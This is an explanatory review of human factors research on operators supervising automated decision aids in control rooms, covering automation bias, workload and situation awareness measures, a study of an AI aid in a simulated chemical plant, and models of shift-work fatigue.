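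A simple model shows how to work out such a standard. Suppose an operator checks the tank for leaks every T hours. Each check costs c in time lost from other work. The software misses λ leaks an hour on average, and an unnoticed leak does damage worth L an hour. A leak that starts at a random moment runs for T ÷ 2 hours on average before the next check, so

cost per hour = c ÷ T + λ × L × T ÷ 2

This cost is lowest when

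T = √(2c ÷ λL)

If the software misses one leak every 1,000 hours, and an hour of leaking costs 500 times as much as a check, the best interval between checks is two hours. If better software misses one leak every 100,000 hours, the best interval is 20 hours, which is longer than a shift. An operator with the better software who checks every 12 hours is therefore more careful than the standard requires. Yet a missed leak would run for six hours on average before this operator found it, and an investigator who saw only the damage might well call the operator complacent.

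The model assumes that every check reveals the leak and that damage builds up steadily. If the pump downstream runs dry after an hour, the operator has to check far more often. Plant staff could dispute all of these numbers, but without a standard of this kind, researchers can report only that someone missed a failure.

### Three aids compared

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, set a standard for what people should check and recorded what they did check. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, a task that places much the same demands on people as a control room. Valves could leak, block or stick open, and sensors could fail. Students had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. They also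 had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

The students were split into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and the third had one that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid did both and, once the student agreed, carried out the actions.

Everyone worked by hand in the first of five 40-minute blocks. The aids were available in the next three, and correctly diagnosed six faults in each. A seventh fault occurred at the end of the fourth block, and the aids diagnosed it wrongly. Everyone worked by hand again in the fifth block.

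| | No aid | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis, advice and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses in blocks 2 to 4 | 91% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Time to identify a fault | longer | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time with oxygen out of range | longer | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who got the seventh fault wrong | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
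| Manual control in block 5, compared with block 1 | better | better | better | slightly worse |

All three aids helped when their diagnoses were correct, and the one that acted helped most. Students using it also reported the largest drop in workload. The wrong diagnosis misled many students in every aided group, and the differences between the three aids were no more than expected by chance.

Only the loss of manual control clearly depended on the degree of automation. Students whose aid had left the actions to them were better at keeping the oxygen in range at the end than at the beginning, because they had been practising, but students whose aid had acted for them were not. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak, and the difference reached significance when they combined the two less automated groups. Students in all the groups diagnosed faults by hand as well as before, or faster.

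This only partly tests the third case. Students began the fifth block after a short break, knowing that the aid was off, so they did not have to work out halfway through a fault what the machine had been doing. The result is therefore evidence about lost practice, with little bearing on operators who have lost track of what the machine is doing.

All three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment, but students with the most automated one ordered the repair nearly eight seconds sooner because they accepted the diagnosis faster. They saved some of this time by checking less. On the most complex faults, where a full check meant intervening in the system to see how it responded, they skipped that step more often.

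Students had to click on a reading to see it, so the researchers knew which ones each student had viewed. They had also identified beforehand which readings were merely relevant to each diagnosis and which were necessary to confirm it. Over the three aided blocks, students looked at fewer relevant readings but kept checking about 93.5 per cent of the necessary ones. They had mostly learned which readings they could skip, but counting all readings together would have made them look increasingly complacent.

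Even so, the standard defines a complete check, and a complete check isn't always worth doing. The students received a flat 70 euros, so nobody can calculate what a check was worth to them. But the researchers had told them to check every diagnosis, so anyone who didn't was at least ignoring an instruction.

### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

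Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what such people had taken in. It had 88 students, all with the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not checked all the necessary readings.
- Four had checked them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower.
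- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

This favours the attention account, since only one person in 11 had the evidence in mind and went against it. But the students answered the questions after they had committed themselves, so some may have seen the low flow, accepted the aid's explanation and then remembered the value that explanation implied.

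### One first failure per person

Both experiments depend on an unexpected failure. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, argues that people respond especially badly to the first failure because it surprises them completely. In other slides, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, he points out that a failure can be so rare that the typical user never meets it. Many operators may see only one serious failure of a dependable aid in their career, so a plant most needs to know how they respond to the first.

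Each participant can supply only one. After it, they know that the aid can be wrong, and they trust and check it differently.

This makes the harms of automation much harder to measure than the benefits. In the three-aid experiment, each group of 14 students received 252 correct diagnoses (18 each) and 14 wrong ones (one each). With the first of the aids, 6 of the 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis (43 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 18 to 71 per cent).

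Comparing aids is harder still. If one aid misleads 30 per cent of people and another misleads 60 per cent, an experiment with 14 people in each group has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. It would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance. To have the same chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between the second and third aids (50 and 36 per cent), it would need nearly 190 in each group. The experiment was therefore too small to support the finding that commission errors did not depend on the degree of automation.

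Researchers can learn more from each first failure by recording a finer measure than right or wrong, such as how long a person took to notice the failure or how far the process strayed. They can also combine experiments, but the results vary widely. In two earlier studies with the same kind of task, 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75 per cent did in the other.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

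An aid can fail by giving a wrong diagnosis or by giving none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared these failures in another process control simulation. People worked through several trials with a perfect aid, which made their diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Then, without warning, the aid disappeared for one group and was wrong for another. A control group never had an aid.

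Wrong advice from the automated aid reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose aid disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate. This comparison is fairer than earlier ones, which did not make wrong and missing advice equally unexpected.

The likely reason is that operators can notice missing advice more easily than a wrong diagnosis. Wickens and colleagues treat the response to missing advice as a sign of complacency. But an operator who can see that the aid has gone is closer to the third case than to the first, in which nothing on the screen suggests a problem. So their result does not show that a leak detector that fails to report a leak is safer than one that reports the wrong fault. The evidence they cite on alarms suggests that false alarms are more of a problem than misses.

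One recommendation is that an aid show when it is less confident. Another option is to show the operator the data behind the advice. Wickens describes two pooled experiments on air traffic control, with 48 participants who had experience of the work. A decision aid that had been perfectly reliable recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft too close to another. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's heights graphically, which the ordinary radar screen does not do. The first failure harmed this group's performance much less, and they also did slightly better when the aid was right. Wickens counts 15 studies of displays or explanations that make automation easier to understand. Twelve found that these reduced the harm from a failure, and none found that they increased it.

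### Does more automation make failures worse?

Wickens calls the general pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree stands, the harder it falls. The more the automation does, the more it should help when it works and hurt when it fails.

Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers calculated Kendall's tau for each one, which measures the correlation between the systems' ranking by degree of automation and their ranking on an outcome. Tau is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

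| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. The benefit during normal running is the best supported. The workload result just missed significance, and two experiments found clearly higher workload with more automation. On situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. Ranks also don't show how large any of these effects are, so a plant can't use them to judge whether the benefit is worth the risk.

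The figure for situation awareness is hard to interpret because Onnasch and colleagues counted commission errors as a sign of lost awareness and included groups working without automation as the lowest degree. The three-aid experiment contributed a tau of −0.71, which is exactly the value that results when people without an aid do best and the three aids tie. This result shows that having an aid was worse than having none when the diagnosis was wrong, but not that a higher degree of automation was worse than a lower one.

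Onnasch and colleagues also concluded from the meta-analysis that people are much more vulnerable to a breakdown once the machine chooses the action. This is plausible, because choosing an action helps a person remember the state of the process. But of the six experiments that compared aids for analysing with aids for choosing or acting, only two measured manual performance after a breakdown. Their average tau was −0.90, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both.

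Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and that those four give little support to the predictions. This is a fair reason to be cautious about applying the results to a refinery, but only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect.

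The rankings leave out a risk found in another of the four studies, which tested airline pilots with aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, pilots did worse with wrong advice than with no aid, despite their professional experience and even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended an action than with the one that only identified where the ice was.

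The main exception since then is the nuclear simulator experiment by Jamieson and Skraaning, in which licensed crews carried out procedures with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and neither workload nor performance in the failure scenarios changed as the model predicted.

Wickens and colleagues raised several objections in their reply. The strongest is that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures kept working. Better support might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, which is useful to know, but that doesn't show how crews perform when the support itself is wrong. The crews' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern.

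They also object that eight crews in each condition may be too few to reveal a difference in failure performance. The small sample cannot explain the rise in situation awareness, which was a positive finding. For that finding, they criticize the measure, which asked crews how important various readings were. A well-trained operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

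Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real control rooms. Answering it would require testing licensed crews with several degrees of automation and an aid that fails once without warning. Each crew can experience a first failure only once, so an experiment with three aids would need about 126 crews to distinguish an aid that misleads 30 per cent of crews from one that misleads 60 per cent.

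## Workload and situation awareness in the control room

Workload is the demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity. Situation awareness is perceiving what the process is doing, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the example of the leaking tank, an operator may perceive that the level is at its set point and the inlet valve is 85 per cent open. They understand the situation if they realise that the controller is making up for lost liquid. They anticipate correctly if they expect the level to fall once the valve is fully open.

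A decision aid can reduce both workload and situation awareness. If it reports a leak at the drain valve and recommends closing the isolation valve, the operator has less to do but may never find out why the inlet was so far open. An operator who traces the leak by hand works harder and learns more about the state of the plant. In an alarm flood, the operator may be overloaded and understand very little. Low workload is therefore not evidence of good awareness, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

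### Too little to do

One simple way to express workload is as a ratio:

workload = time the task requires ÷ time available

On a quiet night, an operator's checks might take three minutes of each hour, a workload of 5 per cent. If a low-level alarm then sounds three minutes before a pump runs dry, and tracing the fault takes ten minutes, workload rises to 333 per cent of the time available. The average over a 12-hour shift would still be about 6 per cent, so a company that looked only at averages might conclude that the operator could take on a second unit.

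Low workload can also do harm before an alarm, because operators with little to do may check the process less often and so have an out-of-date picture of it when something goes wrong. Young and Stanton proposed in 2002 that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of it. In their driving simulator, drivers with more automation gave fewer correct answers on a secondary task per second spent looking at it. This fits the theory, but drivers with time to spare may have seen no need to hurry.

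Watching for a rare event can also be tiring, even though the operator seems to be doing nothing. Extra duties might help an operator who is bored from having too little to do, but they would distract one who is already working hard to spot a small change.

### How researchers measure workload

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they performed. In the original version each rating runs from 0 to 100. People also compare the six items in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times they choose it:

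workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Many researchers leave out the weights and average the six ratings. Suppose an operator gives these answers after an upset:

| | Mental | Physical | Time | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 80 | 10 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Weight | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The weighted score is 73 and the plain average is 55. Control-room work takes little physical effort, so the plain average can make a hectic hour look moderate.

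A secondary task measures how much capacity an operator has left over from the main job. An operator might press a button whenever a light comes on, and slower presses than usual would suggest that the plant is taking up more of their attention. The secondary task can also be part of the job, such as the carbon dioxide log in Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulation, where late entries could show that students were busy.

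Mental effort also widens the pupils, typically by a few tenths of a millimetre, and tends to raise the heart rate. Resting pupil size and heart rate differ from person to person, so researchers compare each person with their own baseline.

### How researchers measure situation awareness

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests awareness directly. The researcher freezes the simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator about the plant, for example how far open the inlet valve is, whether the tank is losing liquid and whether the level alarm will sound in the next ten minutes. The score is the percentage of answers that match the simulator's record. If every question has three possible answers, someone who guesses will get about a third right, so a score of 40 per cent is poor.

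In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers question operators while they work, with the screens left on. They usually record how long each answer takes and whether it is right. An operator who knows where to find the inflow reading can score well without having memorised it.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a self-rating method. Its ten-item version uses a scale from 1 to 7 for each item and groups the items into three parts. Understanding covers the quantity and quality of information and how familiar the situation was. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply covers the person's alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity.

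SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

SART scores run from −14 to 46. Suppose an operator's ratings total 12 for understanding and 16 for supply, both with and without an aid, but the aid lowers the total for demand from 15 to 9. The score rises from 13 to 19, although reported understanding has not changed. SART therefore partly measures workload and is a poor way to find out whether an aid has reduced workload at the expense of understanding.

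| Measure | What it disturbs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Little, if people answer afterwards | Short peaks, and anything people have forgotten |
| Secondary task | The main job, if people attend to the extra task instead | Demands on abilities that the extra task does not use |
| Pupil size | Little, apart from the tracking glasses | Whether the cause was effort, light or sleepiness |
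| Heart rate | Little | Whether the cause was effort, stress or movement |
| SAGAT | The scenario, which has to stop; the questions also hint at what to watch | Knowledge that people look up instead of remembering |
| SPAM | The work, because people must answer while doing it | Awareness in people too busy to answer quickly |
| SART | Little, if people answer afterwards | Whatever people don't know they have missed |

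SAGAT is impossible on a running plant, because nobody can freeze a refinery.

### Ninety-two people and a formaldehyde plant

The fullest recent test of these measures in a process plant comes from a group of researchers in Italy, Ireland, Denmark and Austria. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the design. Ninety-two people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The researchers split them into four groups of 23 and gave each group more support than the one before. All of them received a short video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, then worked through three scenarios in the same order:

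- The pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. The backup took time to start, so the participant had to slow a pump to keep the tank pressure up.
- A fault in the heat recovery section threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. The participant could not repair it from the control room and had to keep the reactor cool for 18 minutes.

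*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts of the fourth group's aid. A probability model based on the physics of the plant identified the fault and compared possible actions. In the first scenario it recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which had learned by trial and error, narrowed this to 5.6. If the second program chose a value outside the recommended range, the aid ignored it.

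Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed the logs of 87 participants. They estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network, which combines linked probabilities, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictors. Almost everyone succeeded in the first scenario. The other two were harder:

| Group | Support | Nitrogen supply fault (network) | Alarm flood (network) | Alarm flood (regression) |
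|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 22% | 31% |
| 2 | Alarms coloured by priority, paper procedures | 87% | 52% | 38% |
| 3 | Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 36% | 43% |
| 4 | The same, with the AI aid | 91% | 31% | 45% |

For the alarm flood, the network ranks the group with coloured alarms and paper procedures first, while the regression ranks the group with the AI aid first. The regression's ranking is partly a result of how the model is built. It treats the group number as a quantity with a single weight, so each step from group 1 to group 4 has to change the odds of success in the same direction. The regression therefore cannot rank group 2 first, but the network can.

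Direct comparisons between neighbouring groups support only part of each ranking. Colouring the alarms was associated with significantly fewer failures in the flood scenario (p = 0.034). Seven of the 31 comparisons between groups 1 and 2 were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance, and five of the seven came from the flood scenario. Moving the procedures from paper to screen made little difference. Adding the AI aid did not significantly change the failure rate in any scenario.

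The aid made people much faster when there were few alarms. In the analysis by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the average time to switch the nitrogen valve to manual fell from 276 to 107 seconds in the first scenario and from 267 to 63 in the second. For the alarm flood, Amazu and colleagues define "response time" as survival time, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds, so a longer time is better. The group with the aid did worse in that scenario, averaging 680 seconds against 788 without it, but the difference was not significant.

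### One experiment, several papers

Other papers report on workload and awareness, but they do not add independent evidence, so a reduction they all attribute to the aid counts as one finding. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe 48 participants in two groups, with and without the aid. One of their tables calls the groups G3 and G4, and their significance levels for reaction and response times almost match those for groups 3 and 4 of the 92 participants. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports 47 participants and uses the same dataset. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reports 41 and cites that dataset.

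The NASA-TLX scores give little evidence that the aid reduced workload. Overall workload, mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ between the two groups. Only frustration was lower with the aid (p = 0.02). With seven comparisons, the usual correction requires a p-value below about 0.007, so this difference could be due to chance. Mietkiewicz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the aid noticeably reduced workload.

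The papers also give different formulas for the overall score. One is the average of the six ratings, and the other, from Amazu and colleagues, is the square root of that average. The difference would not matter for a rank-based test, because taking the square root keeps the scores in the same order, but researchers who reuse the data should check which version they have.

### Smaller pupils

The strongest evidence of lower workload comes from the eye tracker. In the 2025 physiological analysis, people with the aid had smaller pupils during the critical alarm (p = 0.0029), after adjusting for their pupil size earlier in the run. The averages were about 3.3 millimetres with the aid and 3.5 to 3.6 without it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues interpret this as lower mental load.

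The result has three weaknesses. First, pupil size did not change with the scenario (p = 0.768). If it tracked workload, it should have been larger in the alarm flood than in the simple pressure fault. Second, people with the aid spent more time looking at the recommendation box. Pupils shrink when people look at something brighter, so the box's brightness could have affected pupil size, and the baseline was measured before the alarm, when people had less reason to look at the box. Third, the degrees of freedom imply that the test treated 91 measurements as independent, although each person could contribute three. Measurements of the same person are more alike than measurements of different people, so the p-value is probably too small.

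The other signals did not settle the matter:

| Signal | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|
| Pulse | Lower in every scenario, but not significantly (p = 0.148) |
| Skin temperature | No significant difference (p = 0.633) |
| Skin conductance, a sign of arousal | No significant difference in any scenario (p = 0.288 to 0.468) |

The pulse result shows why a baseline matters. In the earlier analysis, which used raw averages, the group with the aid had a lower heart rate, and the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Much of that difference may have existed before the first alarm. In both groups, the pulse was also highest in the first and easiest scenario, perhaps because people were nervous at the start.

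### Did people with the aid understand less?

SART ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but SPAM scores were significantly lower with the aid. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too heavily on the aid's guidance, while those who worked through the ordinary procedures came to understand the situation better. Abbas and colleagues also found lower awareness scores with the aid, although their abstract says awareness increased.

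This would be a clear warning if both groups had answered the same questions, but they didn't. The researchers put three questions to each participant during a run and scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| First question | Which of two alarms to verify first, and why | What the aid was about |
| Second question | Why the alarm had sounded, and what the participant intended to do | What the aid had suggested, and whether it was clear what to do and why |
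| Third question | What would now change in the system, and why | The same |

The timing of the questions also differed. Most participants heard them at about the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, but according to the dataset's description (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*), those with the aid heard them right after specific actions.

The first question therefore can't show which group knew more about the plant. Only the third question was worded the same for everyone, and people with the aid scored significantly lower on it too. This is the programme's best evidence that the aid reduced understanding, but it could be biased, because the researchers who scored the answers had to know each person's group to ask the right questions.

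Abbas and colleagues found higher awareness scores among people who acknowledged the aid's suggestions more and kept closer to the values it recommended. This fits poorly with the explanation that people relied too much on the aid, because those who followed it most closely should then have understood least. But two of the three questions were about the aid itself, so people who had read its suggestions carefully would have found those questions easier. A fairer test would ask both groups the same questions about the plant at the same moments, and have recordings of the answers marked by someone who did not know which group each person was in.

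### Predicting failure from the logs

Operators can't wear eye trackers on every shift, but a plant's control system already records alarms, valve movements and the screens operators open. Amazu and colleagues tested whether a Bayesian network and a regression could use such records to predict which runs would fail. The network classified 89.5 per cent of runs correctly and the regression 86 per cent. On average, 23 of the 82 runs in a test set had failed. The network identified 18 of these and wrongly flagged three or four of the 59 successful runs.

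A much simpler method is nearly as accurate. By the network's estimates, predicting failure in every alarm flood and success in every other run would be right about 82 per cent of the time. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which scenario was running, but operators in a real control room do not know in advance what kind of fault they will face.

The number of alarms was the most informative item in the logs, but it was counted over the whole run. In the flood scenario, a run counted as a failure when the reactor's highest temperature alarm sounded. The count includes that alarm, so it is partly a record of the failure. To be useful as a warning, the model would have to use only data from the first few minutes.

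Reaction time did not predict failure. People who switched to manual control sooner were no more likely to save the plant. This matters for judging the aid, because its largest benefit was faster reactions.

The researchers then added the questionnaires to the model. People who reported higher workload on the NASA-TLX were more likely to have failed, and those who rated their own awareness highly on SART were less likely to have failed. But they filled in both after the run, when many would have known how it had ended, and people who knew they had overheated the reactor would probably not report a good grasp of the situation. The SPAM answers, which were collected during the run, did not improve the model enough to be kept in it. Overall accuracy was 84 per cent, no better than with the logs alone.

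Abbas and colleagues come closer to a usable warning with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a sequence of readings comes from a few underlying states and estimates the current state at each moment. Their model had three states and updated every second. During alarm floods, one state appeared only in the runs of people who failed, often well before the failure. They report an accuracy of 95.8 per cent. However, they identified the failure state by comparing the model's output with the known results, so the figure needs confirming with new participants and, above all, new faults.

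### The nuclear regulator's test facility

The NRC began a research programme in 2012 because much of its guidance on control rooms rested on studies from aviation and defence. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) outline its history in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*. The first three experiments tested novices on a low-cost simulator. The fourth tested formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. A former operator on the research team played the senior operator in that experiment and directed the participants, which kept the runs similar. The programme can also draw on former plant designers, risk analysts and the regulator's own staff.

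Lin and colleagues found that operators and the programme's novices gave similar overall workload ratings, though only for simple tasks that did not include diagnosing a fault.

Volume 6 reports two experiments on emergency procedures. Participants acted as reactor operators in a crew of three, with one of two degrees of automation. Under management by consent, the automation acts only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects.

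The higher degree of automation did not consistently make the work easier. In some scenarios, people under management by exception reported more time pressure and a higher workload, particularly on the less complex tasks. This is probably because an operator who has to approve each step sets the pace, while one who can only object has to check each step before the automation carries it out. People responded faster with more automation in some tasks but not others. With less automation, the most demanding task was detection (watching a reading for a change), which supports the view that monitoring is hard work even when it involves few actions.

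Trust ratings did not differ overall between the two degrees of automation, but participants' general attitudes to automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used it and what they thought of it. Some people expected automation to be nearly perfect, and Watkins and colleagues suggest that this expectation may influence how automation affects their workload and performance.

The workload measures did not always agree. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX and a second questionnaire and gave quick ratings, while sensors recorded the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen, as well as heart activity. The sensors picked up effects of automation and task type that the ratings sometimes missed. Watkins and colleagues take this as a reason to use several measures together.

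Recording several measures of workload is sensible, but it makes the results harder to interpret. In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015), Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues studied 150 people operating a simulated military ground vehicle. The individual measures were reliable, but they did not rise and fall together as they would if they all reflected a single quantity. A researcher who records ten signals and finds that one has changed therefore can't conclude that workload in general has changed. It is safer to choose the main measure in advance and say what kind of demand it should detect.

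### Three levels of automation on the railway

Balfe and colleagues found a much clearer reduction in workload in their rail signalling experiment. The signaller set every train's route at the lowest level of automation. Trains followed predefined paths at the middle level, and software like Automated Route Setting chose the routes at the highest. The researchers measured performance, workload ratings and what the signallers were doing, in normal and disrupted running.

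Workload ratings fell with each step up in automation, even during disruption. The fall during disruption is surprising, because signallers in the field study by Balfe and colleagues had strongly disagreed that the software performs well when trains are disrupted. Software that makes some poor choices may still save more work than it causes. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. The middle level brought much of the benefit, and Balfe and colleagues suggest that it could do so at lower cost and complexity.

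The rail and nuclear results may differ because of what the automation took over. Each step in the rail experiment removed a task that signallers would otherwise have done by hand many times an hour. In the nuclear experiment, the step from consent to exception removed only the approval, and the operator still had to do all the same checks. A plant that wants to know whether new automation will reduce workload should therefore list the tasks operators will stop doing and the checks they will have to do instead.

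## Fatigue: causes, measures and limits on working hours

At five in the morning, an operator on a first night shift may have been awake for 22 hours and at work for ten. The operator's body clock is near its daily low, and nothing has happened since midnight. If the operator misses the falling level in the feed tank, the cause could be lost sleep, the time of day, the time spent on the task or boredom.

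These causes need different remedies. A nap makes up for some lost sleep but does not reset the body clock. A short break helps someone who has stared at a screen for two hours, but does little for someone who slept only four hours. An alarm can fully rouse a bored operator, but one who is short of sleep may still reason slowly after hearing it.

A study of one cause therefore provides little evidence about the others. Rested students who watch a dull display for two hours at midday show the effects of time on task and boredom, but not of a night shift. People who stay up all night for a test at 5 a.m. show the combined effects of long wakefulness and the body clock. Sleep researchers separate those two by having volunteers live on a 28-hour day in a laboratory without daylight. The body clock stays on a cycle of about 24 hours, so over several weeks the volunteers reach the same number of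 hours awake at every point in that cycle. No plant could run shifts like that, so field studies of night work nearly always measure a mixture of these effects.

### Why detection falls during a long watch

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on patrol missed submarines. In the experiment he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face one step a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and the rate changed little over the rest of the two hours. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse.

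Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. One explanation is that monotony lowers arousal, which fits Mackworth's finding that the stimulant Benzedrine prevented the decline. Another is that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. People often report a high workload on the NASA-TLX after such a watch, which would be odd if they had been idle. Others argue that attention drifts to more interesting thoughts.

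People may also demand more evidence before they respond because they have learned that signals are rare. Suppose someone detects 84 per cent of signals and responds wrongly to 16 per cent of non-signals (false alarms), which gives a sensitivity, d′, of 2. An hour later they detect only 74 per cent of signals. If their false alarms have fallen to 9 per cent, d′ is still 2, and they have only become more cautious. If false alarms are still at 16 per cent, d′ has fallen to 1.6, and they have become worse at telling signals from non-signals. Parasuraman found in 1979 that sensitivity fell mainly when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

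The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. For example, occasional practice alarms would help most if operators had stopped expecting signals. Mackworth's task also differs from plant work. His signals vanished within a second and came 24 times an hour, whereas a low tank level stays on the screen and an operator may wait months for a serious fault.

### The two-process model

The standard account of sleepiness combines lost sleep with time of day. Alexander Borbély proposed it in 1982, and Daan, Beersma and Borbély gave it a full mathematical form in 1984. Sleep pressure, S, runs from 0 to 1. It rises towards its ceiling while a person is awake and falls towards zero during sleep:

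awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t ÷ 18.2)

asleep: S = S₀ × e^(−t ÷ 4.2)

S₀ is the pressure when the person last woke or fell asleep, and t is the number of hours since then. The time constants, 18.2 and 4.2 hours, come from the 1984 paper. In 18.2 hours awake, pressure rises 63 per cent of the way to its ceiling. Sleep removes 63 per cent of the pressure in 4.2 hours, so the first hours of sleep reduce it the most.

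The other process is a daily rhythm, C, which runs on the body clock whether or not the person has slept. In the 1984 model, it raises and lowers the levels of sleep pressure at which people fall asleep and wake. To estimate sleepiness at a given hour, researchers can subtract it from the pressure:

sleepiness = S − C

The 1984 paper used a slightly lopsided wave for C. A symmetrical wave with a height of 0.1, a peak at 5 p.m. and a low at 5 a.m. is accurate enough for an example.

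Suppose an operator normally sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. The equations then give a pressure of 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime. On the day of a first night shift, the operator gets up at seven as usual, takes no nap and works from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. (The last column is calculated before rounding.)

| Time | Hours awake | Sleep pressure S | Daily rhythm C | Sleepiness S − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
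| 5 p.m. | 10 | 0.48 | +0.10 | 0.38 |
| 7 p.m., shift starts | 12 | 0.53 | +0.09 | 0.44 |
| 11 p.m., usual bedtime | 16 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 5 a.m. | 22 | 0.73 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| 7 a.m., shift ends | 24 | 0.76 | −0.09 | 0.84 |

On this scale, the operator is a third sleepier by 5 a.m. than at bedtime. About half of the increase comes from the six extra hours awake and half from the body clock. A nap from 2 to 4 p.m. would lower the 5 a.m. figure to 0.73 by reducing sleep pressure, but it would not change the body clock's contribution. The operator is sleepiest at the end of the shift, just before driving home.

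The equations work less well for people who sleep too little for weeks. They predict that sleep pressure rises slightly over a few days and then levels off. In 2003, Van Dongen and colleagues limited healthy adults to four or six hours in bed a night for 14 nights. The participants' reaction times kept getting worse until the end, when they were impaired by as much as they would have been after one or two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose early and then barely changed. Later models add a slower process to account for the continued decline in reaction times.

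### What scheduling software can predict

Companies can compare rotas with software built on similar ideas. SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness) began as a model for the US military. It replaces sleep pressure with a reservoir of 2,880 units. Each minute awake drains half a unit, and sleep refills the reservoir faster when it is emptier. After 22 hours awake, someone who started fully rested has lost 660 units and has 77 per cent left. The model then adds a daily rhythm, with dips at night and in the afternoon, and a penalty for grogginess after waking. The resulting effectiveness score estimates the person's speed on a reaction-time test compared with their rested speed.

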